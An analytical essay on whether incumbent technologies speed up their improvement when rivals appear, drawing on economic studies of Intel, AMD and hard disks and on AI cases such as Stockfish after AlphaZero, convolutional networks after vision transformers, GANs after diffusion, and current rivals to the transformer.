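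The model predicts an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition and then falls. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern among British firms, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, patenting rose as the gap between price and cost narrowed from about 13% of the price to about 5%, and fell as the gap closed further. Because innovation can also change how much competition a firm faces, Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition caused by policies such as privatisation and the European single market, and found the same pattern.

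Later studies are less consistent. Some found an inverted U in France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa. One using American data found that innovation fell as competition increased, and one using Spanish data found that it rose. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative.

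### What Intel would have done without AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) used prices, sales and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004 to estimate what customers wanted and how efficiently Intel and AMD turned research into faster chips. They then simulated the industry without AMD. In that simulation, Intel improved its chips 4.2% faster than the two firms did in competition.

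The reason is that processors last, so most sales are to people who already own one. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. A monopolist that stopped improving its chips would soon have sold one to almost everybody who wanted one, so it would have to compete with the chips its customers already owned. Without AMD, Intel could also charge about 50% more, which would make each upgrade more profitable. This is a good reason to doubt that an incumbent without a rival would do no research, at least where products are durable.

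The result doesn't hold for every market. In other simulations, competition sped up innovation when customers cared a lot about quality and little about price, or when enough first-time buyers arrived that upgrades mattered less. To get that extra 4.2%, the monopoly spent about twice as much on research as the two competitors combined. So a large increase in an incumbent's research budget is weak evidence of a comparable increase in performance.

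Goettler and Gordon also tested what happens if a firm that is behind can't learn from the leader. The firm gave up after falling seven steps behind, and the leader then slowed down. Intel and AMD avoided this partly because they licensed technology to each other. This suggests that spillover from a rival can help firms with an old technology keep up a deliberate response, because a firm that can borrow the rival's ideas is more likely to stay close enough for research to be profitable.

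### Rival firms and rival technologies

These studies mostly concern rival firms, which are different from rival technologies. A firm that faces a new technology can adopt it, and some firms sell both the old and the new. Intel and AMD sold the same kind of chip, so neither could respond to the other in this way. Competition between technologies may also increase without changing the number of competing firms.

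*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) provides more direct evidence from hard disks. It examines why established manufacturers were slower than newcomers to make smaller drives as these replaced larger ones. Established firms had lower costs and a strong reason to move early, since doing so could discourage others from entering. But the new drives took sales from their old ones, as Arrow's argument predicts, and this loss of sales explains at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers.

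An earlier draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013) reports that, across several generations of drives, only about half of the established firms ever adopted the new size, and they did so about two years after the newcomers. In the estimated model, established firms' willingness to switch to 3.5-inch drives peaked just before demand took off in 1988, then collapsed because about a dozen firms were already making them. Firms that had waited too long could still have made the new drives, but they no longer expected to profit from them.

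In these papers, innovation means adopting the new drive. They show why a company might stay with the old product, but not whether it then improves that product faster. A firm protecting its existing sales could raise its research budget or collect the profits while they last.

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020), another study of the industry, covers the years in which about a dozen makers merged into three. It found that innovation levels off as competition increases. If the same is true of competition between technologies, firms that already compete hard may respond little when a rival technology appears.

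### When to expect a deliberate response

Four conditions make a firm more likely to respond deliberately: it has a large sunk investment in the old technology, it cannot adopt the new one, the old one can still be improved, and the firm expects the new one to take a while to take over.

Sunk investment is money a firm can't recover, such as the cost of specialised factories. Sunk investment alone explains why firms keep using an old technology, but not why they improve it. If an old plant costs 60 a unit to run and a new one would cost 70 a unit including construction, the owner should keep the old plant open even if it never improves. De Liso and Filatrella, in a chapter on the persistence of old technologies, separate this kind of cost analysis from intentional improvement. Sunk investment encourages improvement when existing equipment and skills make it cheap, for example when a company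 can replace one machine instead of building a new production line.

A firm that can adopt the rival has to compare investing in it with improving the old product. An improvement that costs 20 million and returns 48 million is the worse choice if the same money would return 80 million in the new technology. Adner and Snow's *Bold Retreat* describes firms that redouble their efforts on the old technology because they lack the skills or money to switch, or because they think they can defeat the new one. A firm may also have the skills to switch but arrive after others have taken the profits, as the late hard disk makers did.

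Each improvement costs more as a technology nears its physical limit, so even a strong threat can't produce much progress once the affordable improvements have run out. Under De Liso and Filatrella's equation, an improvement that cost 20 million at the start would cost about 54 million halfway to the limit, which is more than even an eight-year contest would return (48 million).

Managers decide whether to approve the spending based on how long they expect a rival to take to win over their customers. If they wrongly believe that a rival is ten years away, they may pay for a burst of improvement that never earns its money back. Loyal customers slow the rival down, but they also make each improvement less urgent, because many of them would stay without it.

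## Did older AI methods improve faster when new ones overtook them?

Older AI methods often kept improving after new ones overtook them, but there is little evidence that the new methods made them improve faster. The closest case is chess, where the leading conventional program began improving much faster, but only after it adopted a neural network, the main idea behind its rival. In image recognition, text and image generation, researchers revived older networks by training them better and borrowing from newer designs. Part of the newer networks' original lead came from their training methods.

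### Chess before and after AlphaZero

Chess has an unusually good record because programs can play each other thousands of times. The Elo scale turns the results into ratings, and only the differences between ratings matter. A player with a lead of D points expects to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

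The incumbent was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008. It examines millions of positions a second using alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. At the end of each line, an evaluation function estimates who is winning. Until 2020, Stockfish's developers wrote this function by hand, using factors such as king safety and pawn structure.

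In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. It used a large neural network and ran on special chips. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws, while examining far fewer positions. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with little memory and a fixed minute per move, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions. Volunteers soon built an open version, Leela Chess Zero. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, it uses a single network, as AlphaZero does, both to propose moves and to estimate the result.

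Stockfish had been improving quickly without any such threat. Hair, in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, played 57 versions of the program against each other, with 5,600 games for each. From one December to the next, Stockfish gained 206 points in 2013, then 104, 96 and 96 in the following three years. The largest gain coincided with the launch of Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that tests each proposed change over thousands of games.

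Stockfish's progress then slowed, before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaZero. In Hair's updated list, the April 2017 version was only about 4 points stronger than the December 2016 version, less than the margin of error. In August a forum user asked why Stockfish had made no progress for two and a half months.

For later years, the best source is Stockfish's *Useful data*, which reports a tournament between Stockfish versions 7 to 15. The developers ran it with three sets of opening positions, which give slightly different results. The table combines these results with the release dates in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Stockfish*.

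| Versions | Period | Elo gained | Elo per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 8 | January to November 2016 | 87–97 | 104–117 |
| 8 to 9 | November 2016 to February 2018 | 40–50 | 32–40 |
| 9 to 10 | February to November 2018 | 56–64 | 67–78 |
| 10 to 11 | November 2018 to January 2020 | 24–32 | 21–28 |
| 11 to 12 (first with a neural network) | January to September 2020 | 174–217 | 279–347 |
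| 12 to 15 | September 2020 to April 2022 | 174–222 | 107–137 |

In the two years up to February 2018, almost all of which came before AlphaZero, Stockfish gained 61 to 70 points a year. In the next two years it gained 41 to 48 points a year. On this comparison, Stockfish improved more slowly after AlphaZero appeared.

A shorter comparison gives the opposite result. Stockfish's rate of progress roughly doubled from the period before version 9 to the ten months after it, which looks like a response to AlphaZero. But it then fell to the lowest rate in the table, just when a response seemed most likely. Leela began to challenge Stockfish in the main computer championship in early 2019, and according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, its strength gave Stockfish's developers a "motivation boost". They also had far more computing power. The Stockfish team thanked one volunteer for connecting a whole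 data centre to Fishtest throughout the year, which at times brought the total to 17,466 processor cores.

So the developers had a motive and the means, and progress still slowed. Without that motive and those means, it might have slowed even more, because a handcrafted evaluation function may have had little room left to improve. We have no good comparison to test this, since every other strong chess program faced the same rival.

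### How a small network fitted into the old program

The breakthrough came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Four months after AlphaZero's announcement, *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) described a neural network small enough to evaluate positions on an ordinary processor. The network is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

Each input to the network is a 0 or a 1 that records whether the player's king is on a particular square while a particular piece is on another square. The first layer has a column of 256 weights for each input, and it adds up the columns whose inputs are 1. The network does this once from each player's point of view. Three much smaller layers then turn the resulting 512 numbers into 32, then another 32, and then a single score.

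Most of the work is in the first layer, but the program doesn't have to redo it for every position. After a move,

new total = old total − columns for inputs that changed to 0 + columns for inputs that changed to 1.

A chess game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings, so computing a total from scratch takes about 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. An ordinary move without a capture changes two inputs, so updating the total takes 512 additions and subtractions. The program has to start again only when a king moves, and only from that player's point of view. In Nasu's shogi network, the first layer holds about 32 million weights and the other layers fewer than 18,000, so the network can store a lot of knowledge with little computation per position. When Stockfish's developers switched off this updating and recomputed the totals each time, the program searched 46% fewer positions a second and lost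 about 68 Elo points.

Even with the shortcut, the network is about half as fast as the handcrafted function. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that it is still worth using because the developers trained it to predict the score that the old function would give after a moderately deep search. Each evaluation therefore provides some of the benefit of searching deeper. In the first large test, in August 2020, the version with the network was about 93 points stronger, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*.

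Estimates for the whole release, Stockfish 12, vary more. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports a gain of 130 Elo points over the previous version, well below the 174 to 217 in the table. The table's figures come from very short games, which usually have fewer draws and so show larger differences. They also include the effect of other changes to the program since January.

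### How much of the gain came from the rival?

If the rival is the neural network in general, nearly all of the acceleration after 2020 was spillover. It is also a clear case of absorption, because Stockfish's developers kept their search and replaced the handwritten evaluation function with a neural network. When they deleted the old function in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*.

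If the rival is AlphaZero and its descendant Leela, NNUE owes less to it. Nasu calls AlphaZero the only neural-network program known to match the best shogi programs, but notes that NNUE's structure differs greatly from AlphaZero's. Shogi programmers had for years used evaluation functions with huge numbers of learned weights, updating the evaluation after each move in the same efficient way. Nasu extended that method from a simple sum to a network with several layers. The success of neural networks in Go had already led others to try them in shogi, so something like NNUE might well have appeared without AlphaZero.

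Stockfish's first networks learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated itself. In June 2021, its developers adopted a network trained on Leela's games, which the rival project had published under an open licence. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) welcomed the move and promised more cooperation. The immediate gain was only about 3 points, according to test results in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021).

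The data became more useful as the developers learned how to use them. In the forum thread *Leela data worth +20 elo* (Schröder, 2022), a programmer reported that networks trained on both programs' data were about 20 Elo points stronger than those trained on Stockfish's alone. One of Stockfish's developers added that training on Stockfish's data first and then on the mixture worked better than using the mixture throughout, and that nobody knew why.

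Stockfish gained 348 to 419 points between versions 11 and 15, so 20 points is about 5% of the total. That share may understate Leela's contribution, because the developers also chose network designs that learned well from the combined data. The Stockfish team credited Stockfish 14's improvement to Leela's data, a larger network and a new training program that ran on graphics chips. By Stockfish 18, the team could train on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

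NNUE spread because it was strong and needed little computing power. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that Leela needs a powerful graphics card to play at its best, while NNUE runs on a standard personal computer. Leela had beaten Stockfish in the championship finals of May 2019 and April 2020, but Stockfish regained the lead after adopting NNUE and kept it. The Leela Chess Zero team reported that almost all the top programs had followed. A forecast in April 2020 that large networks would displace conventional chess programs would have been half right, because Stockfish kept its search and its users but gave up its handcrafted evaluation.

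The burst didn't last. Stockfish 17, from September 2024, was 108 to 165 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 14, from July 2021. That is 34 to 52 points a year, about the same rate as in the two years before NNUE. Elo may understate recent progress, because strong programs draw most of their games. In Stockfish's own tests, the older version needed 6 times as much thinking time to match the newer one in fast games, and 16 times as much in slower ones. Still, a forecaster who had extended the trend of 2020 to 2022 would have expected far more improvement.

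*PAWN* (2026) rates the first Stockfish at 2,747 and Stockfish 18 at 3,692, a gain of about 55 points a year since 2008. These ratings depend on games against many other programs, so they aren't directly comparable with results from matches between versions of Stockfish.

### Image recognition and the under-tuned baseline

Stockfish's handcrafted function was a well-tuned baseline, since Fishtest had checked thousands of changes to it before the network replaced it. By contrast, researchers comparing neural network designs often tune the new network carefully but use an old one that nobody has retrained for years. They then credit the new design with gains that come from progress in training.

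The best-known example comes from ImageNet, a test in which a network assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, had dominated it since 2012. In 2020 Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. This network cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. After training on 300 million extra images, their largest model scored 88.6%, while a large convolutional network trained on the same images scored 87.5% and needed about four times as much computing.

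Most researchers used smaller models and compared them with ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) retrained ResNet-50 without changing its design. It distorted and blended the training images, used a newer optimiser and made many more passes through the data. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) first retrained ResNet-50 with a recipe similar to those for vision transformers, then redesigned it step by step. It compared the result, ConvNeXt, with Swin, a popular vision transformer.

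| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Training cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, usual older recipe | 76.1% | 90 passes |
| ResNet-50, recipe like the transformers' | 78.8% | 300 passes |
| ResNet-50, its own new recipe, short version | 78.1% | 100 passes, 60 GPU-hours |
| ResNet-50, its own new recipe, medium version | 79.8% | 300 passes, 220 GPU-hours |
| ResNet-50, its own new recipe, long version | 80.4% | 600 passes, 440 GPU-hours |
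| Swin, smallest version | 81.3% | 300 passes |
| ConvNeXt, smallest version | 82.0% | 300 passes |

With these numbers we can split the rival's published lead into two parts:

published lead = (new design, new recipe − old design, new recipe) + (old design, new recipe − old design, old recipe).

Swin's published lead over ResNet-50 was 5.2 points (81.3 − 76.1). Part of that lead is the advantage of Swin's design when both networks get modern training, and the rest is the effect of the modern recipe on ResNet-50. With the transformer-style recipe, the design accounts for 2.5 points and the recipe for 2.7. With the recipe tuned for ResNet-50 and the same number of passes through the training data, the design accounts for 1.5 points and the recipe for 3.7. Better training therefore accounts for between half and 70% of the lead.

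No training recipe is neutral for such a comparison. Wightman and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 and a similar-sized transformer with two recipes, one tuned for each, and found that either network could perform better depending on the recipe. In the fairest comparison, each design has its own best recipe and the same budget for finding it.

Much of ResNet-50's improvement came before the vision transformer appeared. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) raised the network's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.3% two years before the vision transformer, partly through small design changes and a larger network that acted as a teacher. On these figures, ResNet-50 gained about 4 points in the three years up to that paper and only about 1 in the next three, when it reached 80.4%. A chart that showed 76.1% before the vision transformer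 and 80.4% afterwards would wrongly suggest a sailing ship effect, in which the old network improved sharply as soon as it had competition. The design's potential had been higher than its commonly quoted score all along.

Only part of the training recipe came from the rival. Researchers working on convolutional networks had developed several of its main techniques for blending and distorting images before 2020, and the newer optimisers came more from work on language transformers. The retraining therefore reflected both spillover from the rival and general progress in training methods, an outside cause that affected both technologies.

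ConvNeXt is better evidence that the design itself improved. After better training had raised ResNet-50 to 78.8%, changes to its structure added another 3.2 points. Many of these changes imitated transformers, including larger filters, a first layer that divides the image into patches, and fewer of the steps that reshape the signal between layers. ConvNeXt still has no attention, the mechanism that lets patches exchange information in a transformer. The improvement counts as spillover from transformers. The motive was partly scientific, since Liu and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the transformer mattered.

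The result also held with much more computing. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) used up to 110,000 chip-hours to train a convolutional network on about four billion labelled images. The network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, similar to the published results of vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of computing.

Whether convolutional networks regained wide use depends on the task, and in some tasks they had never lost it. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) retested newer designs for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans. It found that well-configured convolutional networks were still the best, and attributed many contrary claims to weak baselines. But for large general-purpose vision models, most developers have stayed with transformers. Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, is a transformer with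 seven billion parameters. Meta also trained small convolutional networks, called ConvNeXt models, to imitate it on devices with little computing power. The older design therefore benefits from the newer one's training, much as Stockfish benefits from Leela's.

### Text

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and keep a summary of the earlier words in a fixed-size memory. The most popular kind, the LSTM, has gates that control what enters, leaves and stays in the memory. A transformer has direct access to all the earlier words, and during training it can process a whole passage at once.

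Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) that comparisons between language models could be misleading. They gave several designs the same large-scale automatic search for good settings. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a small collection of newspaper text, a well-known LSTM from 2014 had scored 78.4, and newer designs had published scores of 65.4 and 62.4. After the search, a standard LSTM reached 58.3.

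The newer designs beaten in this comparison were also recurrent, so the result wasn't a comeback against the transformer, although people sometimes cite it as one. The paper appeared only a month after the one that introduced the transformer. Hardly anyone had noticed the threat by then, so the paper can't have been a response to it.

Unequal tuning can create a false lead. Suppose two designs are equally good, and each one's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 100 settings for the new design and only one for the old should expect the new one to lead by about 2.5 points. If the researcher tries 10 settings for the old design, the expected lead is still about 1 point. Inventors naturally spend more time on their own design, so this can happen without any cheating.

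The LSTM's record on this test doesn't show acceleration either. Its perplexity fell by about 10% a year from 2014 to 2017. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom then reduced it to about 50 with a modified LSTM in *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019), a fall of about 7% a year. The test was small and researchers were losing interest in it, so the slowdown reflects where they were working more than it reflects the LSTM's limits.

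The two methods competed more directly in translation. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) applied techniques that had appeared with the transformer to a recurrent translator. On a standard English–French test, where higher scores are better, the improved recurrent system scored 41.0, compared with 39.0 for Google's earlier recurrent system and 40.7 for a large transformer. The paper also tested hybrids, and found that a transformer was better at reading the sentence while a recurrent network was as good or better at writing the translation. Google Translate used this combination by 2020, so the recurrent network kept an important role for a while.

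Better training couldn't remove every disadvantage of LSTMs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared them with transformers of the same size. Both predicted words near the start of a passage about equally well, but after roughly the first hundred words or word fragments, only the transformers continued to benefit from extra context. LSTMs also had to process a passage in order, so they made poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. As companies began to train on far more text, this inefficiency mattered more than a point or two of perplexity.

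The xLSTM changed the design to deal with both problems. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues presented it in *xLSTM* (2024). Instead of a list of numbers, its main version keeps a table, which it updates as

new memory = f × old memory + i × (value × key).

The key is a pattern that the network can use later to look up the value. The gate f controls how much of the old memory the network keeps, and i, which can be much larger than 1, lets it give new information priority over old. Because this version doesn't feed its previous output back into its gates, a chip can process many words of a training passage at once.

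In a comparison of models with about 400 million parameters, trained on 15 billion word fragments, the xLSTM reached a perplexity of 13.4, against 14.3 for a transformer (lower is better). The improvement came from changes to the LSTM's design, and retuning alone would not have been enough. Beck and colleagues found that an ordinary LSTM inside a modern network scored about 26. Adding the new gates reduced this to about 18, and the larger memory reduced it to 13.5.

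This is also one of the few AI cases with evidence of a deliberate response. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM in the 1990s, led the work on the xLSTM and co-founded a company to develop it. But the xLSTM appeared about seven years after the transformer, which had long since taken over. In 2025 the team trained a version with seven billion parameters on 2.3 trillion word fragments. It performed about as well as several other models of its size and generated text faster, but the xLSTM has not regained the LSTM's old position in language modelling.

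### Image generation

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced the most realistic artificial images of the late 2010s. A GAN trains one network to generate images and a second to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Training can become unstable, and the generator may learn to make only a few kinds of image. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, are easier to train, but they originally took dozens or hundreds of steps to generate a picture, while a GAN needs only one.

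Dhariwal and Nichol reported in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) that diffusion models had overtaken GANs at generating images. Researchers usually compare image generators by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide, their best diffusion system scored 3.9, compared with 7.0 for BigGAN-deep, a GAN from 2018.

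The GAN improvement that followed is the best candidate for a sailing ship effect among the three network contests. BigGAN-deep had been the standard GAN on this test for more than two years when *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) reached 2.3, only nine months after diffusion took the lead. No diffusion model matched that score until the end of 2022.

The timing fits, but the cause is less clear. StyleGAN-XL built on GAN research already under way, and it borrowed a method that Dhariwal and Nichol had used to steer diffusion models towards a chosen category of image. It also relied on networks already trained to recognise ImageNet's categories. FID uses a similar network to judge images, and *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) showed that a generator can improve its FID by matching that network's features without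 producing better pictures. Some of the GAN's recovery may therefore reflect how FID is calculated rather than better pictures.

GANs could also compete on a larger scale. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced GigaGAN, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its FID was 9.1, slightly better than the 9.6 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used diffusion model. GigaGAN took about 4,800 GPU-days to train, compared with 6,250 for Stable Diffusion, and generated an image in 0.13 seconds. But people comparing the pictures still often preferred those from the best diffusion models, so GigaGAN didn't win many users.

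*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) then introduced R3GAN, a GAN redesigned from scratch to see how good one could be. Its second network compares a generated image with a real one, instead of scoring each image separately as is usual, and two penalties stop its scores from changing too abruptly. This made training stable enough to drop most of the tricks that earlier GANs had needed.

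On images of faces, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the GAN it was designed to replace. On small images of everyday objects, it scored about 2.0 in a single step, close to a leading diffusion model that needed 35 steps. In shorter trial runs on the faces, removing StyleGAN2's tricks raised its FID from 7.5 to 12.5. The new training objective lowered it only to 11.7, and modernising the networks, partly along the lines of ConvNeXt, lowered it to 7.0. Most of the recovery came from the newer network design, which included ideas that convolutional networks had adopted from transformers.

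*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found under-tuned baselines among GANs as well. With enough tuning and repeated attempts, most of the supposedly improved versions it compared reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original. Some of the progress that GANs seemed to make before diffusion appeared was therefore not real either. In any test of acceleration, an exaggerated rate of progress before the rival appears can hide a real increase afterwards.

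Work on GANs has continued since R3GAN. In 2025 Hyun, Lee and Heo built a GAN entirely from transformers in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* and reached an FID of about 3.0 on ImageNet in one step. Later that year Lin, Yang and colleagues lowered the one-step score to about 2.4 in *Adversarial Flow Models*, which combines GAN training with a method closely related to diffusion. The best diffusion models had scored below 1.5 by then, but they needed many steps.

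GANs have not regained their place as the standard way to generate images from a description, but some diffusion models use part of the method. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, and its developers used a GAN-style second network to train the part that turns them back into sharp pictures. Sauer, who had worked on *StyleGAN-XL*, later used the same kind of training to cut the number of steps a diffusion model needs from dozens to between one and four.

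## What now rivals the transformer and the large language model, and how has the incumbent responded?

The most successful rivals to the transformer are substitutes for attention that need less computation, and companies that build large language models already use them in their products. Rivals to the language model itself, such as world models and agents that learn mainly from experience, have wealthy backers but have not yet beaten language models at the work people use them for. Language models have meanwhile improved rapidly on tests meant to expose their limits. There is little evidence that a rival caused this, and most of the methods behind the gains were developed before the rivals posed a threat.

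### Four levels at which displacement could happen

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to make it better at reasoning and carrying out tasks. A rival could replace only one of these design choices.

| Level | Incumbent | Main rivals | What would survive a rival's victory |
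| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network design | Transformer | State-space and linear-attention models | Training method, text generation, chips |
| Way of generating text | One token at a time, left to right | Diffusion language models | Usually the transformer, and the chips |
| Training method | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning | World models, agents that learn from experience | Neural networks, often transformers, and the chips |
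| Deep learning itself | Large networks that learn from data | Symbolic search | Little beyond the tests and the data |

People often confuse replacing the transformer with replacing today's language models or deep learning as a whole. Most diffusion language models are transformers, so they could take over text generation completely without displacing the transformer. Similarly, a forecast that something will replace the transformer is much weaker than a forecast that something will replace deep learning, because the replacement could be another kind of neural network.

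### Linear attention and the fixed-size memory

A transformer's attention layer compares each new token's query with a stored key for every earlier token, then mixes the values that belong to the best matches. Doubling the length of a text doubles the number of stored keys and values and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to read the whole text.

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a memory of fixed size, much as the xLSTM does. Many recent versions update it with a "delta rule":

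new memory = faded old memory + β × (value − what the faded memory returns for this key) × key.

The number β sets how strongly the layer corrects itself. If the memory already returns the right value for a key, the correction is zero. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size memory forward, but their update comes from equations for systems that change over time.

A fixed-size memory can save a lot of space. In the Chinese model Kimi K3, each of the parallel units in a layer has a memory table of 128 by 128 numbers, or 16,384 in all, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention unit with keys and values of 128 numbers each would store 256 numbers per token, so it would need more space than the table after 64 tokens and about 15,600 times as much after a million.

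But a table this size can hold at most 128 unrelated keys without mixing them up. *HydraHead* (2026) explains that the fixed size limits a model's ability to find distant details and copy exact tokens, and *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives the same reason for not removing attention entirely. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that the original Mamba, Hyena and RWKV models, which removed attention entirely, all stayed below 15 billion parameters.

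Large models therefore use linear attention in hybrids. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, provides the best controlled comparison. Moonshot trained two models of 48 billion parameters on the same data, one with full attention in every layer and one with linear attention in three of every four layers. The hybrid did better on Moonshot's tests and generated very long texts up to six times as fast. In smaller runs, hybrids reached the same quality with about 14% less computing. For people who work with short texts, the advantage is real but modest.

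Moonshot then used the design in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In the launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot ranks K3 behind the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but ahead of the other models it tested.

### Hybrids in released models

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 model releases by how they handle earlier text. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid. Hybrids made up 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to late September.

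These counts overstate how far rival designs have spread, because Tan and colleagues also count models that mix different kinds of attention. They class a model as a hybrid if some of its layers attend to the whole text and others attend only to the last few thousand tokens, even though it contains nothing from a rival design. The releases also come from only 14 model families, so one company's decision can add several hybrids to the count.

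Their list of eleven leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, gives a clearer picture:

| How the model handles earlier text | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Linear layers for about three in four, some form of attention in the rest | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Attention only, but many layers read a selected, compressed or nearby part of the text | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
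| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |

Five of the eleven use the rival's mechanism in most of their layers, but three of those five come from one company, Alibaba. All eleven still have some way of looking up individual tokens, which is what the transformer does best. At this level, the transformer seems to be absorbing the rival's mechanism.

It's too early to say that every large model will go the same way. K2-Horizon uses the oldest approach on the list, yet *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranks the model's largest version first or second among open-weight models at its release on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks. MiniMax, another Chinese company, started with a linear hybrid, went back to full attention, and then moved to a mixture of full and selective attention. When it went back to full attention, its staff explained that the efficient designs had done worse at multi-step reasoning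 in larger models and that their software was immature.

Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can extend this count to the strongest models, since those companies don't publish their designs.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns by filling in tokens hidden at random. To generate text, it starts with a row of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats until no blanks remain. Because it can fill several blanks in one step, it can generate text faster than a model that produces one token at a time.

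The main objection to diffusion models has been the amount of compute needed to train them. A widely cited study from 2025 estimated that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as a left-to-right model to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to find out where that figure came from. They measured the gap by dividing the compute a diffusion model had used by the compute a left-to-right model would need to reach the same score.

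| Diffusion model | Training compute, relative to left-to-right |
| --- | --- |
| Whole passage at once, scored over random token orders | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they actually use | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate networks for finished and unfinished text | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 16, same design | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8, same design | 4.6 times |
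| Blocks of 4, same design | 3.0 times |

The first improvement required no new training. Earlier researchers had scored diffusion models on random token orders that the models never use when they write, so part of the incumbent's lead came from the scoring method. The other gains are real, but most come from making the rival more like the incumbent. A block model finishes one block before it starts the next, so with single-token blocks it would write from left to right. Smaller blocks also leave fewer tokens to fill in at the same time, so the model loses some of its speed.

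Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a company uses a model after training it. Wang and colleagues cite open-weight diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as comparable left-to-right models, one of which uses blocks of 16. Let T be the cost of training a left-to-right model and S the cost of running it over its lifetime. If the extra speed reduces running costs in proportion, the diffusion model is cheaper overall when

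6.3 × T + S ÷ 2.5 < T + S,

or when S is more than about 9 times T. A company with a very popular model might reach that point. At the tenfold speed that some commercial systems report, S would need to be only about 6 times T.

These experiments were small compared with the training of a leading model. Wang and colleagues trained each model once and did not tune the learning rate separately for each design, though the gap held when they tripled the compute for a few models. They also cite two studies in which diffusion models overtook left-to-right models when both were trained many times on the same limited data, which could matter if developers run short of new text.

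The backers of diffusion language models include the start-up Inception Labs, which sells a fast one called Mercury, and the chip company Nvidia. One of Nvidia's models can generate text either by diffusion or one token at a time, so the incumbent has begun to absorb this rival too.

### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs. He regards large language models as a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion.

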